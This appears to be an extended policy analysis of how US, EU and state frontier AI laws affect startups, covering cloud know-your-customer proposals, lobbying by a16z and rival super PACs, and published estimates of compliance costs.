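
Cloud providers often host finished models, so they could also monitor how people use them. But Ansari (2026) warns in *Beyond Training* that checking individual requests would intrude on users' privacy far more than recording the size of a training run.

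### The attempts to make it law

| Attempt | Customers covered | What it would have done, or would do | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department proposal, January 2024 | Foreign | Make providers verify identities and report large training runs | Apparently never finalized |
| SB 1047, 2024 | Anyone renting enough compute to train a covered model | Make cluster operators identify customers, keep records and be able to shut them down | Vetoed |
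| AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Mainly foreign | Control exports of advanced chips and some model weights, with effects on cloud services | Not enforced since May 2025 |
| Remote Access Security Act, 2025–26 | Foreign | Let Commerce control remote use of restricted chips | Passed by the House only |

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) proposed know-your-customer rules for cloud providers. Providers would have had to collect every customer's name, address, payment details, contact details and internet addresses, but verify only foreign customers and foreign owners. An owner was anyone who controlled the customer or held at least 25% of it, so an American startup could have faced an identity check because of one foreign shareholder.

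The proposal would also have required providers to report any deal with a foreign customer that could lead to the training of a large model with potential uses in cyberattacks. Providers would have had 15 days to report the estimated compute, the start and end dates, the type of chip, how the customer protected its model weights, and any serious security breaches in the previous four years. The department would have set the technical criteria for such models separately, and the proposal contained no exemption for small customers.

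If the customer rented through a foreign reseller, the report could reach the government up to 30 days after the deal. A 10^20 cluster needs 29 days to complete a 10^26 run at 40% of peak speed, so a run that began at signing could finish before the report arrived. The maximum civil fine was $250,000 (before adjustment for inflation) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was higher. For a $70 million rental, about the price of a 10^26 run in 2024, the maximum would be $140 million.

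The duty to report training runs came from Executive Order 14110, so it lost its basis when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The identity checks came from a different order, which Trump had signed in January 2021. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* lists the rule as proposed, based on a copy from March 2025, and no final version appears to have followed.

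SB 1047's cluster section made no distinction between American and foreign customers. An operator would have needed written procedures for any customer renting enough compute to train a covered model. It had to:

- record the customer's identity, contact details, means of payment and business purpose
- assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model
- check this information again if the customer repeatedly rented that much compute
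- keep records of access to the cluster
- be able to shut down promptly any computing the customer was using to train or run models

The shutdown requirement would have made cloud providers enforce the rules as well as keep records. But the section applied only to operators of clusters that could perform at least 10^20 operations per second at peak, so a startup could have avoided it by renting 50,000 chips from a smaller provider. SB 53 has no equivalent section.

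Export rules have a narrower purpose, mainly to keep advanced chips away from China. Commerce announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the Diffusion Rule and told officials not to enforce it. National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* concluded that, once the rule was formally gone, no US export control would restrict renting cloud computing. The rule may not have been formally repealed yet. According to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026), Commerce had planned to rescind parts of the Diffusion Rule through another rule, which it withdrew from White House review in March 2026.

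The Remote Access Security Act would give Commerce more power over cloud services. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*. Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) explains that the bill leaves Commerce to decide which chips, countries and uses to control. IAPS, a think tank, argues in its brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* that the Senate version defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly.

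The remote-access bill was still only a proposal in mid-November, according to Reuters' *Nvidia warns chip buyers of legal risks tied to China AI access* (2026). In early December, congressional leaders agreed to add three chip bills to the annual defence legislation, but the remote-access bill is not among the three that Eastland names in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Even if it passes, it would cover only access by foreign persons. It could restrict a Chinese startup renting Nvidia chips in Malaysia, but it would give officials no information about an American laboratory.

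Some export restrictions on cloud services already apply. Kharon, a company that analyses sanctions and export risks, describes guidance from May 2025 under which a provider may need a licence to train a model for a Chinese-headquartered company if the provider knows that the work is linked to military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. The requirement depends on the model's purpose, not on the size of the developer or the training run.

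Ansari argues that Executive Order 14110 showed that cloud reporting is workable. That seems too generous, because the rule that would have required providers to report training runs never took effect. Ansari's stronger point is that the regimes in the EU, the UK and the US all rely on developers' own compute figures and have no independent technical way to check them.

### Splitting a run and renting abroad

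A developer could stay under a per-provider limit by splitting its training among several providers. It doesn't have to connect the clusters, because it can save a half-trained model at one provider and continue training it at another. Banks face a similar problem when criminals break up a large payment to avoid a reporting threshold.

Heim and colleagues reply that a new generation of models usually needs about ten times the compute of the last. If the threshold is just above today's models, a developer would need more than ten providers to hide the next one, and few providers have enough chips. This is a good answer for models ten times above the threshold, but not for those that only just cross it. A startup training a model with 1.5 × 10^26 operations could split the work between two providers, using 7.5 × 10^25 at each, and stay below the threshold at both.

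The paper's other suggestion, that providers measure how fast a customer is using compute as well as the total, would work better here. If the startup spent 60 days at each provider, it would need about 36,000 chips at a time, which either provider could notice long before the total reached 10^26. The startup could rent fewer chips for longer, but its model would come out later. Providers could also share information about large customers, although this raises antitrust concerns and could expose commercial secrets.

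A startup could also rent chips from a foreign cloud without moving its staff. This wouldn't change its duties under the state laws, but officials would lose access to the provider's records. A group of countries could respond by selling advanced chips only to places with similar oversight. Heim and colleagues warn that this restriction could hurt the American chip industry and would work only while the US and its allies kept their lead in chips.

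### When the cloud provider is a rival or an investor

A startup's computing orders reveal when it plans to train its next model and roughly how large the model will be. This information is sensitive if the provider trains competing models, as Google does. Such a provider could use compliance questions to learn about a rival's plans, or delay the rival's access while it checks the answers. Any reporting rule would need to limit who at the provider sees the information and how long a check can delay an order.

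A provider that has invested in a startup profits from its success, so it may not want to report the startup's violations. Heim and colleagues warn that companies with close financial ties, such as Microsoft and OpenAI or Amazon and Anthropic, may collude on false reports. They recommend outside scrutiny, protection for whistleblowers and rules to keep providers sufficiently independent of their customers. They would also count a company's use of its own data centres, so that a developer couldn't avoid oversight by becoming its own provider.

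The 2024 federal proposal addressed part of this problem. In one of its examples, an American company invests in a foreign one partly by giving it cloud credits. The investor would have had to report the deal if it had reason to believe that the foreign company would use the credits to train a large model. But the government would still have depended on the investor to report its own investment.

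The duties could also favour large cloud providers over small ones. i2Coalition's *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024), a response to the proposal, describes most of the group's members as small or medium-sized businesses. The Bureau of Industry and Security's proposal would have let providers adapt their identity checks to their size and let American resellers adopt their supplier's system. A duty limited to customers renting tens of thousands of chips would spare most small providers, because they don't have that many to rent. If the duties drove small providers out of the market, startups would depend more on the large companies they compete with.

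### Public computing for startups

Governments can also supply chips themselves and attach conditions to their use. SB 53 includes a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for California, which the University of California would host if possible. A 14-member consortium would propose its design, cost and rules for choosing users in a report due by 1 January 2027. This part of the law takes effect only if the legislature funds it.

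CalCompute's legal purpose is to support AI that is "safe, ethical, equitable, and sustainable", but the law doesn't require users to test their models. The consortium could recommend a testing condition, such as a risk assessment before a project receives enough chips to train a very capable model.

The EU's AI factories are further along. They give startups and other small companies access to public supercomputers, along with training and technical help. One type of grant, for companies that already know how to use such machines, offers up to 50,000 chip-hours. With the chips in the earlier table running at 40% of peak speed, that would provide:

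50,000 × 3,600 seconds × (4 × 10^14) = 7.2 × 10^22 FLOP

This is less than the 10^23 operations that the Commission uses as a sign of a general-purpose model. Reaching the systemic-risk threshold would take about 140 such grants. Larger grants are available, but most startups will use the factories to adapt models or train small ones.

The European Commission presents the programme as support for "trustworthy" AI, and startups that use it must follow the AI Act like any other company. The programme doesn't appear to have a general requirement to test models for catastrophic risks in return for computing time. Such a requirement would make little sense for a 50,000-hour grant but would be reasonable for a project large enough to approach 10^25 operations. A public operator could also enforce it without the conflicts of interest that a commercial provider faces.

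## Who opposes frontier AI bills in the name of startups?

Venture capital firms, above all Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), have led the opposition to frontier AI bills on startups' behalf. They argue that rules on developing AI models protect the largest companies from new competitors. The bills would have directly bound very few startups, nearly all of them heavily funded labs. For the rest, the argument depends on indirect effects, such as having fewer open-weight models to build on. Startups also disagree about the bills, and several supported them.

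### What Little Tech asks for

In July 2024, a16z's founders published *The Little Tech Agenda* (Andreessen and Horowitz, 2024), using "Little Tech" to mean tech startups, as opposed to the large incumbents. They argued that successful companies lobby for laws that newcomers can't afford to follow, a process known as regulatory capture, and that startups lose out because they have little presence in Washington. They said a16z would therefore support or oppose politicians on this issue alone.

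The agenda contains little about AI itself. Six months later, the firm's head of AI policy gave the details in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* (Perault, 2025). He argues that the law should punish people who use AI to commit fraud or violate civil rights rather than regulate how AI is developed, just as it punishes people who attack someone with a hammer but doesn't regulate how companies make hammers. He writes that a large company can assign dozens of lawyers and engineers to compliance, but a startup can't. He adds that rules on training a model don't directly protect consumers, whereas better-trained prosecutors could enforce existing laws.

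The hammer comparison works well for fraud, because the police can often find and punish the offender afterwards, but it is weaker for an attack that kills thousands of people. In a letter supporting SB 1047, Simon Last, a cofounder of the software company Notion, compared relying on criminal law alone to abolishing background checks on gun buyers because murder is already illegal (Notion, 2024).

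a16z has since moved some way towards rules on models. a16z's *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* suggests that a federal office test for dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons or evading human control. Congress would set the rules for developing models, and states would police harmful uses. Developers would publish a short list of "AI model facts":

- who built the model
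- when they released it and what period its training data covers
- its intended uses and the kinds of input and output it handles
- the languages it supports
- its licence or terms of service

The list a16z proposes is very close to the seven-item report that the state laws require from smaller frontier developers. a16z therefore still disputes mainly the lower tier's other duties, such as incident reporting, and whether states should regulate model development at all. The firm would exempt "less powerful models" rather than small companies, so a startup with a very capable model would still have to publish the list.

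### The letters on SB 1047

SB 1047 passed the California Senate by 32 votes to 1 in May 2024, according to Fortune (2024). The startup campaign against it began in earnest the next month, when Y Combinator, an accelerator that invests in very young companies, sent lawmakers a letter signed by more than 140 founders. Y Combinator's head of public policy called the letter "the voice of 'Little Tech' in California" and said it came together in less than 48 hours, according to Politico's *'Little Tech' brings a big flex to Sacramento* (2024).

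The letter claimed that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software" (quoted in Geek News Central's *'Little Tech' Brings A Big Flex To Sacramento* (2024)). At that stage, the bill required developers to certify their safety work under penalty of perjury. State senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, replied that perjury means knowingly lying under oath, so an honest mistake about a model's risks would not be a crime. In *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024), Wiener also rejected the claim that startups could avoid the bill by leaving California, since it covered any developer doing business there.

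Wiener was right about perjury, but he oversimplified when he wrote that the bill would cover "only large labs, not startups". A small lab could also cross the bill's $100 million threshold for training cost.

a16z made that case in a letter to Wiener in August. a16z (2024) said that many AI startups, including several it had funded, had each raised well over $100 million to pay for training. Such companies would need expensive outside lawyers, while large software companies already employ their own. The firm expected those lawyers to advise listing every conceivable risk, which would make the certificates less informative.

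This is the strongest part of the campaign's direct case, although the letter treats money raised as money spent on one model. A startup that raised $150 million and trained three models for $50 million each would have had no duties under SB 1047. The letter also claims that the bill covered anyone who modified a covered model in any way, but the letter itself quotes the bill's compute threshold for fine-tuning, which was far above what a startup normally uses.

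Engine, a nonprofit that lobbies for startups, made a more careful argument. It accepted that the bill would initially cover only a handful of developers (Engine, 2024). But it worried that developers would have to judge a model's safety before training it, when no one could yet test it, with steep penalties attached. Some companies might decide not to develop models. Startups that buy access to models would then have fewer suppliers, and those that adapt open-weight models would have fewer models to choose from.

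The open-weight part of this argument is plausible because few companies can afford to train a very large model and give it away. Meta, which released Llama 3.1 405B that summer, was one of them. If liability had led Meta to keep its next model private, a ten-person startup unaware of SB 1047 could have lost a source of free models. The AI Alliance, an industry group, also warned that the bill would make startups more dependent on proprietary models. a16z added that startups could suddenly lose a model if the attorney general obtained an order to shut it down.

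None of this would have happened immediately. Wiener and Notion pointed out that no model released by then had used 10^26 operations, so the open models startups were already using would have been unaffected. The shutdown duty also applied only to copies the developer still controlled. Engine does not estimate how many later models companies would have withheld.

Engine and a16z also warned that cheaper computing would gradually bring more startups under the bill. That was a reasonable objection to the bill's compute threshold, but cheaper computing would have made its cost threshold harder to reach.

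### Startups and investors on the other side

Notion builds its products on other companies' models, so it is the kind of startup the indirect argument is about. Last wrote that the company would face no new burdens and was "not concerned about indirect effects" from rules on its suppliers. He thought safety testing by those suppliers would help Notion, because a company that only builds applications can't make someone else's model safe.

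Imbue, a startup that trains its own models, supported SB 1047 even though it described itself, in a statement on the campaign page *Support for SB 1047*, as one of the few companies that might later have to comply. Magic.dev, which makes AI coding tools, also supported the bill, according to *SB 1047 was vetoed but public commentary now can assist*. The same post lists praise from Elon Musk and from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. Musk's xAI, then about a year old, supported the bill too.

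Most organized investors opposed the bill. In September, the National Venture Capital Association (NVCA), which represents hundreds of firms, asked Governor Newsom to veto it. NVCA's *Request for Veto* (2024) mentions compliance costs, liability and the risk that investment would leave California. It also notes that investors expect startups to lose money for years. Newsom vetoed the bill that month, but the main objections in his veto message were not about the cost to startups.

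### Which startups each bill would bind

| Proposal | Startups with direct duties | Possible indirect effects on other startups |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Those spending over $100 million on one model above 10^26 operations, and a few very heavy fine-tuners | Fewer open weights, dearer models, sudden shutdowns |
| RAISE Act, June 2025 | Those that had spent over $100 million in total on frontier models | Developers delay or withhold a model they consider risky |
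| SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | Any with a model above 10^26 operations, but only light duties up to $500 million in revenue | Probably small, because the laws mostly require disclosure |
| Illinois SB 315 | The same | Large developers may pass on the cost of audits |
| Anthropic's framework | Those above 10^25 operations with over $500 million in AI revenue or over $1 billion in AI research spending | Covered developers may pass on the cost of outside evaluation |

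None of these texts would have placed direct duties on a startup that only adapts other companies' models, unless it fine-tuned on an enormous scale. They would not have covered low-budget developers at all. The campaign's argument about direct burdens therefore applies to well-funded laboratories, and it became much weaker after 2024, when the states put those laboratories in a tier with lighter duties.

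The ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which the Senate rejected in July 2025, would have protected startups and large companies such as Google equally from future state laws. Neither California nor New York had a frontier law in force at the time, so the moratorium would not have freed any startup from an existing duty under one. a16z's roadmap is narrower because it would let states keep enforcing laws on harmful uses.

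The campaign continued even against bills with very light duties for startups. In May 2026, the a16z-backed American Innovators Network opposed Illinois's SB 315, whose audit requirement applies only to large developers. OpenAI and Anthropic, which would have to pay for those audits, endorsed the bill, according to Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring*. The Illinois House passed it unanimously.

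### Leading the Future

In August 2025, opponents of state AI laws launched Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections but can't give money to candidates). It works through two affiliates, Think Big for Democrats and American Mission for Republicans. Its nonprofit arm, Build American AI, can run ads about issues without naming its donors.

Its money came mostly from investors and a senior executive at one of the largest AI companies. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $12.5 million each in 2025, and OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna together gave $25 million, according to HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026). The AI search company Perplexity, itself a startup, gave $100,000.

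Public First, a rival network, supports candidates who want stricter rules. The table combines post-election figures from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* with federal filings that Scripps News reviewed in *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Money raised | $125 million | $80 million, half of it from Anthropic |
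| Spending on the midterms | At least $54 million | Over $63 million |
| Spending on Alex Bores's primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |
| Candidates for Congress elected | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |

Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act, lost a Democratic primary for a New York seat in Congress in June 2026. His defeat was Leading the Future's best-known result, but it is hard to attribute to money alone because Public First spent nearly twice as much supporting him. By then, New York had amended the act to exempt startups with $500 million or less in revenue from its fines.

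The 41 victories are also weak evidence of the committee's influence because it backed many candidates in safe seats. Most of its candidates in competitive races lost, according to a WIRED report cited in Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*. One of them was the South Carolina senator Darline Graham. American Mission and Building the Future spent $4.8 million backing her, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

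Sacha Haworth, who runs the watchdog group Tech Oversight Project, told WIRED that the committee was using its spending to try to intimidate lawmakers into avoiding AI regulation altogether. If that was the aim, the spending in the Bores race partly backfired. After OpenAI employees protested, Brockman backed out of a planned donation of another $25 million, and in October the investor Ron Conway said he wouldn't give again. Wiener, the author of SB 1047 and SB 53, won a House seat with Public First's help.

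Leading the Future's choice of candidates doesn't always match the interests of small developers either. In the spring it backed Jay Obernolte in his primary (Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC*). He later introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would replace several state laws, as the super PAC wants. But the bill would also allow fines against frontier developers of any size, which those state laws do not.

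### Sacks, Clark and the charge of regulatory capture

In October 2025, two weeks after Newsom signed SB 53, President Trump's AI adviser, the venture capitalist David Sacks, accused Anthropic of using safety rules to weaken its competitors. Replying on X to a post by Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, Sacks wrote that the company was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

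Clark called the attack "perplexing". He said Anthropic would have preferred a federal standard but had supported SB 53 because Congress was moving slowly. He argued that simple rules with thresholds to protect startups could benefit the whole industry, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

Clark has the better argument on the text of SB 53. Anthropic's revenue puts it in the upper tier, where a developer must follow a safety framework and can be fined for breaking it. Smaller competitors are exempt from both requirement and fines. A company trying to burden its rivals would not normally ask for rules that bind itself and exempt them. Sacks could still be right about the longer term if SB 53 led to stricter laws with lower thresholds, or if the upper tier's duties were much harder to meet for a company that had just reached it.

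In August 2026, after leaving the White House, Sacks repeated the charge on a podcast, where the investor Gavin Baker also criticized Anthropic. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on X that the company tries to design proposals that slow frontier companies and give smaller ones an advantage. Sacks then wrote that a federal regulator would become "a DMV for AI" (DMVs issue driving licences in America), with long queues for model approval. *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'* (Kahn, 2026) reports both posts. None of the three state laws makes a developer wait for official approval before releasing a model, so Sacks's warning applies only to stricter proposals.

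On 17 October, Sacks posted about the draft bill that Anthropic was circulating in Congress. Under the heading "Is 10²⁵ FLOPs Still the Frontier?", he wrote that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies but that it "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces the post.

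He is right that 10^25 operations no longer marks the frontier, and the state laws set their threshold ten times higher. But if the draft keeps the company thresholds in Anthropic's published framework, a developer's compute is not enough to bring it under the bill. Suppose two software companies each train a model with 1.2 × 10^25 operations, and neither spends anywhere near $1 billion a year on AI research:

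| | AI revenue | Covered by the framework? |
|---|---|---|
| Young company | $60 million | No |
| Fast-growing company | $600 million | Yes |

The second company is the best example for Sacks's argument. It might be only a few years old, and its model would be well behind the best ones, yet it would have to publish risk reports and hire an outside evaluator. Raising the compute threshold to 10^26 would exempt it. Even so, the bill could cover "most of Silicon Valley" only if most companies there earned more than $500 million a year from AI or spent more than $1 billion on AI research, or if the government later lowered those figures.

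### Do large companies speak through startups?

Critics of the Little Tech campaign say that it mainly serves investors and large companies. In *The "Little Tech Agenda" is Just Self-Serving Nonsense*, Karpf (2024) points out that a16z had already put nearly $50 million into political committees, mostly one for the cryptocurrency industry. The agenda itself gives the critics some support. In it, a16z objects to regulators stopping large companies from buying startups and to a proposed government tax on unrealized capital gains. Both issues matter at least as much to a startup's investors as to its founders, and allowing the acquisitions would let Big Tech absorb its challengers.

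Large companies have also been allies. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) describes how Meta and Google opposed SB 1047 alongside the Y Combinator founders. OpenAI also opposed it. In November 2024, a16z issued a joint statement on AI policy with Microsoft. Microsoft's *AI for startups* (2024) presents open-source AI and "market-based approaches" as good for companies of every size.

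These alliances are a reason to check the campaign's claims against the bills, but they don't make the claims false. A startup that depends on Meta's open models does share an interest with Meta. And a16z didn't simply follow the largest developers, since its network opposed the Illinois bill that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed. Perault told a Lawfare podcast that the firm wants a level playing field, not special favours for startups.

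The critics' point also applies to the bills' supporters. Anthropic, one of the large developers the bills would regulate, provided half of Public First's money. The letters from Notion and Imbue are better evidence of what startups want because they explained how the bill would affect the companies' own businesses, but two letters can't represent thousands of companies. The 140 signatures on Y Combinator's letter show that many founders were worried, but they are weaker evidence that the bill would have harmed those founders, because the founders had less than two days to consider the letter and it misdescribed the bill's criminal penalties.

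## Do safety rules entrench the largest companies?

A safety rule can entrench large companies if it costs every developer roughly the same amount, because that amount takes a bigger share of a small developer's budget. The state frontier laws largely avoid this by reserving the expensive duties for companies with more than $500 million in revenue. The EU's rules for models with systemic risk have no such exemption, so they are more likely to hold back a small developer. No published study appears to have measured the effect of either, and the few cost estimates are rough.

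### One fixed cost, three budgets

Suppose a rule costs $2 million a year in staff, testing and outside reviewers, whatever the size of the company.

| Developer | Yearly spending | Share taken by the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Low-budget developer | $20 million | 10% |
| Funded laboratory | $1 billion, on compute alone | 0.2% |
| Large technology company | $10 billion | 0.02% |

Relative to its spending, the low-budget developer's compliance burden is 500 times the large company's. It might have to do without five or ten engineers to pay for compliance. The funded laboratory may also be young and have no sales, but it spends $2 million on compute in less than 18 hours.

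The fixed cost therefore hurts low-budget developers most, but the American frontier laws don't cover most of them. It is a much smaller burden for the funded laboratories those laws cover.

Delay could cost a funded laboratory far more than paperwork would. If safety testing held back its only model for a month, the laboratory would spend about $83 million on compute during that month with nothing to sell. This risk is small under the three state laws because none of them requires official approval before release.

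If a small company has to spend a higher share of its budget on compliance, this entrenches larger companies only when it changes what the small company does, for example by leading it to abandon a model, sell itself to a larger company or never start.

### Published estimates of the cost

Only a few people have tried to estimate the cost of rules for frontier developers. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) did so for a draft of the EU's rules. The US Commerce Department estimated the paperwork for a reporting rule it proposed in the Federal Register (2024). Rinehart, an analyst at the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that usually favours light regulation, checked that figure in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (2025) and then estimated the cost of New York's bill in *Why New York’s New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (2025).

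| Who made the estimate | Rule | Estimated cost | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Future Society, a nonprofit that wanted stricter rules | European Parliament's draft of the AI Act, June 2023 | About €0.8 million for a model with 10^24 operations, €1 million at 10^25 and €1.4 million at 10^26 | Salaries, interviews and costs in other industries |
| Commerce Department, which proposed the rule | Quarterly reports on 10^26 models and large clusters | 5,000 hours a year for all companies together | Not explained |
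| Rinehart | The same | 280 to 1,140 hours per company in the first year | Asked three AI chatbots |
| Rinehart | RAISE Act, before its amendment | 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year, then 280 to 1,600 a year | Asked several AI chatbots |

The Future Society assumed that testing a model trained with 10^24 operations would require five extra staff for three months, paid San Francisco salaries. It added the cost of an outside evaluation, a second evaluation in case the model failed the first, and a flat €360,000 for documentation and quality management. It assumed that internal testing would take a third longer with each tenfold increase in training compute.

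On these assumptions, compliance costs 1.34% of the investment in a 10^24 model but only 0.07% of the investment in a 10^26 model. The Future Society concluded that the cost was negligible. But its figures show a clear fixed-cost effect, since the investment in the larger model is about 33 times as large and the compliance cost is only about 70% higher.

Compliance could take a much larger share of a startup's investment. The Future Society assumed that developers buy their chips, which brings the investment in a 10^25 model to €234 million. At Heim and Koessler's price, a startup could rent the chips for that run for about $7 million. If it spent another $10 million on staff, compliance would take about 6% of the total instead of 0.42% (treating a euro as a dollar).

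The estimate also covers only the cost added by the law, and it assumes that every affected company already has people testing its models for danger. That is reasonable for OpenAI but not for a new laboratory. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the safety measures in a draft of the Code with what leading companies already did or had promised to do. Where they overlap, the Code adds little to a leading company's costs, but a newcomer may have to pay for the whole measure.

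The Commerce Department expected between zero and 15 companies to report, all of them "well-resourced technology companies". Split among 15 companies, the department's estimate of 5,000 hours is 333 hours each, or about two months of one person's work. According to Rinehart, the US Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association told the department that its estimate was too low. These groups represent companies that would have had to report, so they had an interest in a high estimate.

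The department also certified that the rule would not significantly affect small businesses, because they can't usually obtain that much computing power. But the size standards it cited go up to $47 million in revenue and 1,500 employees. A laboratory with 60 staff and no sales could meet both limits and still train a model using 10^26 operations. The proposal lost its legal basis when President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, so nobody knows how long the reports would actually have taken.

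Asking a chatbot is a weak method because no developer had yet complied with the RAISE Act, so the chatbots had no compliance records to draw on. Rinehart accepts that such estimates aren't definitive. At $148 an hour, a consultants' rate he quotes, the estimated cost of complying with New York's bill is about $160,000 to $420,000 in the first year. The version he tested still included a yearly audit and applied only to developers that had spent over $100 million on frontier models. Even the highest estimate would be about 0.4% of $100 million.

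Several of the duties that matter most have no published price:

- **Safety frameworks.** There appears to be no estimate of what it costs to write and follow the framework that SB 53 requires.
- **Outside audits.** Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes the Illinois audit as a significant new obligation, but nobody seems to have published a price for it. Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association told the panel that Keith covered that lawmakers still need to define what an AI audit would measure.
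- **The EU Code of Practice.** Its drafters wrote that managing systemic risk "merits significant investment of time and resources", without giving a figure, according to *How to Comply With the EU’s AI Act*. The same article cites a German government estimate of roughly $600,000 to start and $100,000 a year, but that is for high-risk systems such as hiring software.

Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) warn in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* that these reviews may be too expensive for smaller AI companies, because some of the work is the same however narrow the review is. Besides paying the reviewer's fees, a developer needs its managers to negotiate the terms and its staff to sit for interviews, and its lawyers may need to supervise what the reviewer sees. A cheaper review, in which an accounting firm examines the company's organization charts and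 published documents, would reveal much less about whether staff follow the framework.

### What happened after the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the EU began enforcing on 25 May 2018, is the best-studied example of a technology rule that seems to have helped large companies. In *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) studied the outside vendors that websites use for advertising, hosting, measuring visits and similar services.

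Researchers visited more than 27,000 popular websites throughout 2018, using a connection that appeared to be in France, and recorded which technology vendors each site contacted. One week after enforcement of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) began, websites were using 15% fewer vendors. They were more likely to keep the biggest ones, so a measure of concentration in the vendor market rose by 17%. Most of that increase came from vendors owned by Google and Facebook.

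By the end of the year, both changes had disappeared from the market as a whole. Advertising was an exception:

| | One week after enforcement began | End of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Vendors used, whole market | −15% | Back to the earlier level |
| Concentration, whole market | +17% | Back to the earlier level |
| Advertising vendors used | −24% | −6% |
| Concentration among advertising vendors | +25.3% | +6.3% |

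The recovery is hard to interpret. Websites had been adding vendors for years, and Johnson and colleagues had no clean comparison group to show what would have happened without the law. Regulators also fined nobody in this industry until the end of 2020, so websites may have learned that they could ignore the rules. The concentration might have lasted under stricter enforcement.

Johnson and colleagues suggest that websites preferred large vendors because those vendors had better products or seemed less of a legal risk, so the vendors' own compliance costs may not have been the main cause. AI customers could also come to prefer large developers, even if startups can afford to comply. For example, a European company building a hiring tool needs documents from the developer of the underlying model, and it may trust Google more than an unfamiliar laboratory to supply them. The American frontier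 laws give customers less reason to worry, because those laws put no duties on a company that only uses someone else's model.

Websites with only a few EU visitors cut more vendors than those with many. Johnson and colleagues think this may be because the GDPR bases its maximum fines on worldwide revenue, so the possible fine is large compared with what a small European audience is worth. The EU's fines for AI models also depend on worldwide revenue, so a foreign startup with few European customers might leave the EU market.

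Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel (2022) studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. They found that the GDPR drove out about a third of the available apps and that the number of new ones fell by half. Jia, Jin and Wagman (2021) found that venture investment in EU technology companies fell relative to investment elsewhere after the law took effect.

The app study's result applies poorly to frontier laboratories. One person can write an app in a few weeks, so even a modest compliance cost may exceed what the app will ever earn. A company that has spent $70 million on a training run is unlikely to abandon the model to save $1 million in compliance costs. The study is more relevant to low-budget developers, and its result would be a good reason not to extend systemic-risk duties to thousands of small models.

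The investment result is somewhat more relevant, because funded laboratories depend on investors. An investor putting $1 billion into compute won't worry much about $2 million in compliance costs, but might worry about liability or an order to withdraw the laboratory's only product. The GDPR studies could compare thousands of companies, but there are only a handful of frontier laboratories, so one very large funding round can hide any effect of a law.

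### Medium-sized companies and the French threshold

Research on ordinary businesses suggests that the smallest companies don't always bear the heaviest burden. *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* (Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic, 2023) uses data on occupations and their tasks to estimate the share of a workplace's wage bill that pays for compliance work. The share averaged 1.34% between 2002 and 2014. It rose with size up to about 500 employees and then fell.

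One likely reason is that very small businesses are exempt from many rules and very large ones can spread the cost, while medium-sized businesses have neither advantage. The study covers the whole American economy and does not examine AI separately, but frontier laws with size thresholds could produce the same pattern, with the heaviest burden falling on a company that had just passed $500 million in revenue.

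Thresholds can also discourage growth. Many French labour laws apply once a company has 50 employees, including duties to set up a works council and a health and safety committee. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) studied French companies between 1995 and 2007 and found unusually many just below the threshold, a pattern economists call bunching. The paper estimated that the rules were as costly as a 2.3% tax on labour.

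A similar cliff exists at $500 million in revenue. In Illinois, crossing it brings all the large-developer duties, from the yearly audit to the assessments that, as Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) explains, help fund the regulator. Suppose all this costs $5 million a year and the company keeps half of each extra dollar of revenue as profit. It needs $10 million in extra revenue to cover the cost:

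$5 million ÷ 0.5 = $10 million

A company that would otherwise earn between $500 million and $510 million in revenue would therefore make more money by staying at $500 million. If its revenue grows by 2% a year, it could be in that range for a year and might well limit its growth.

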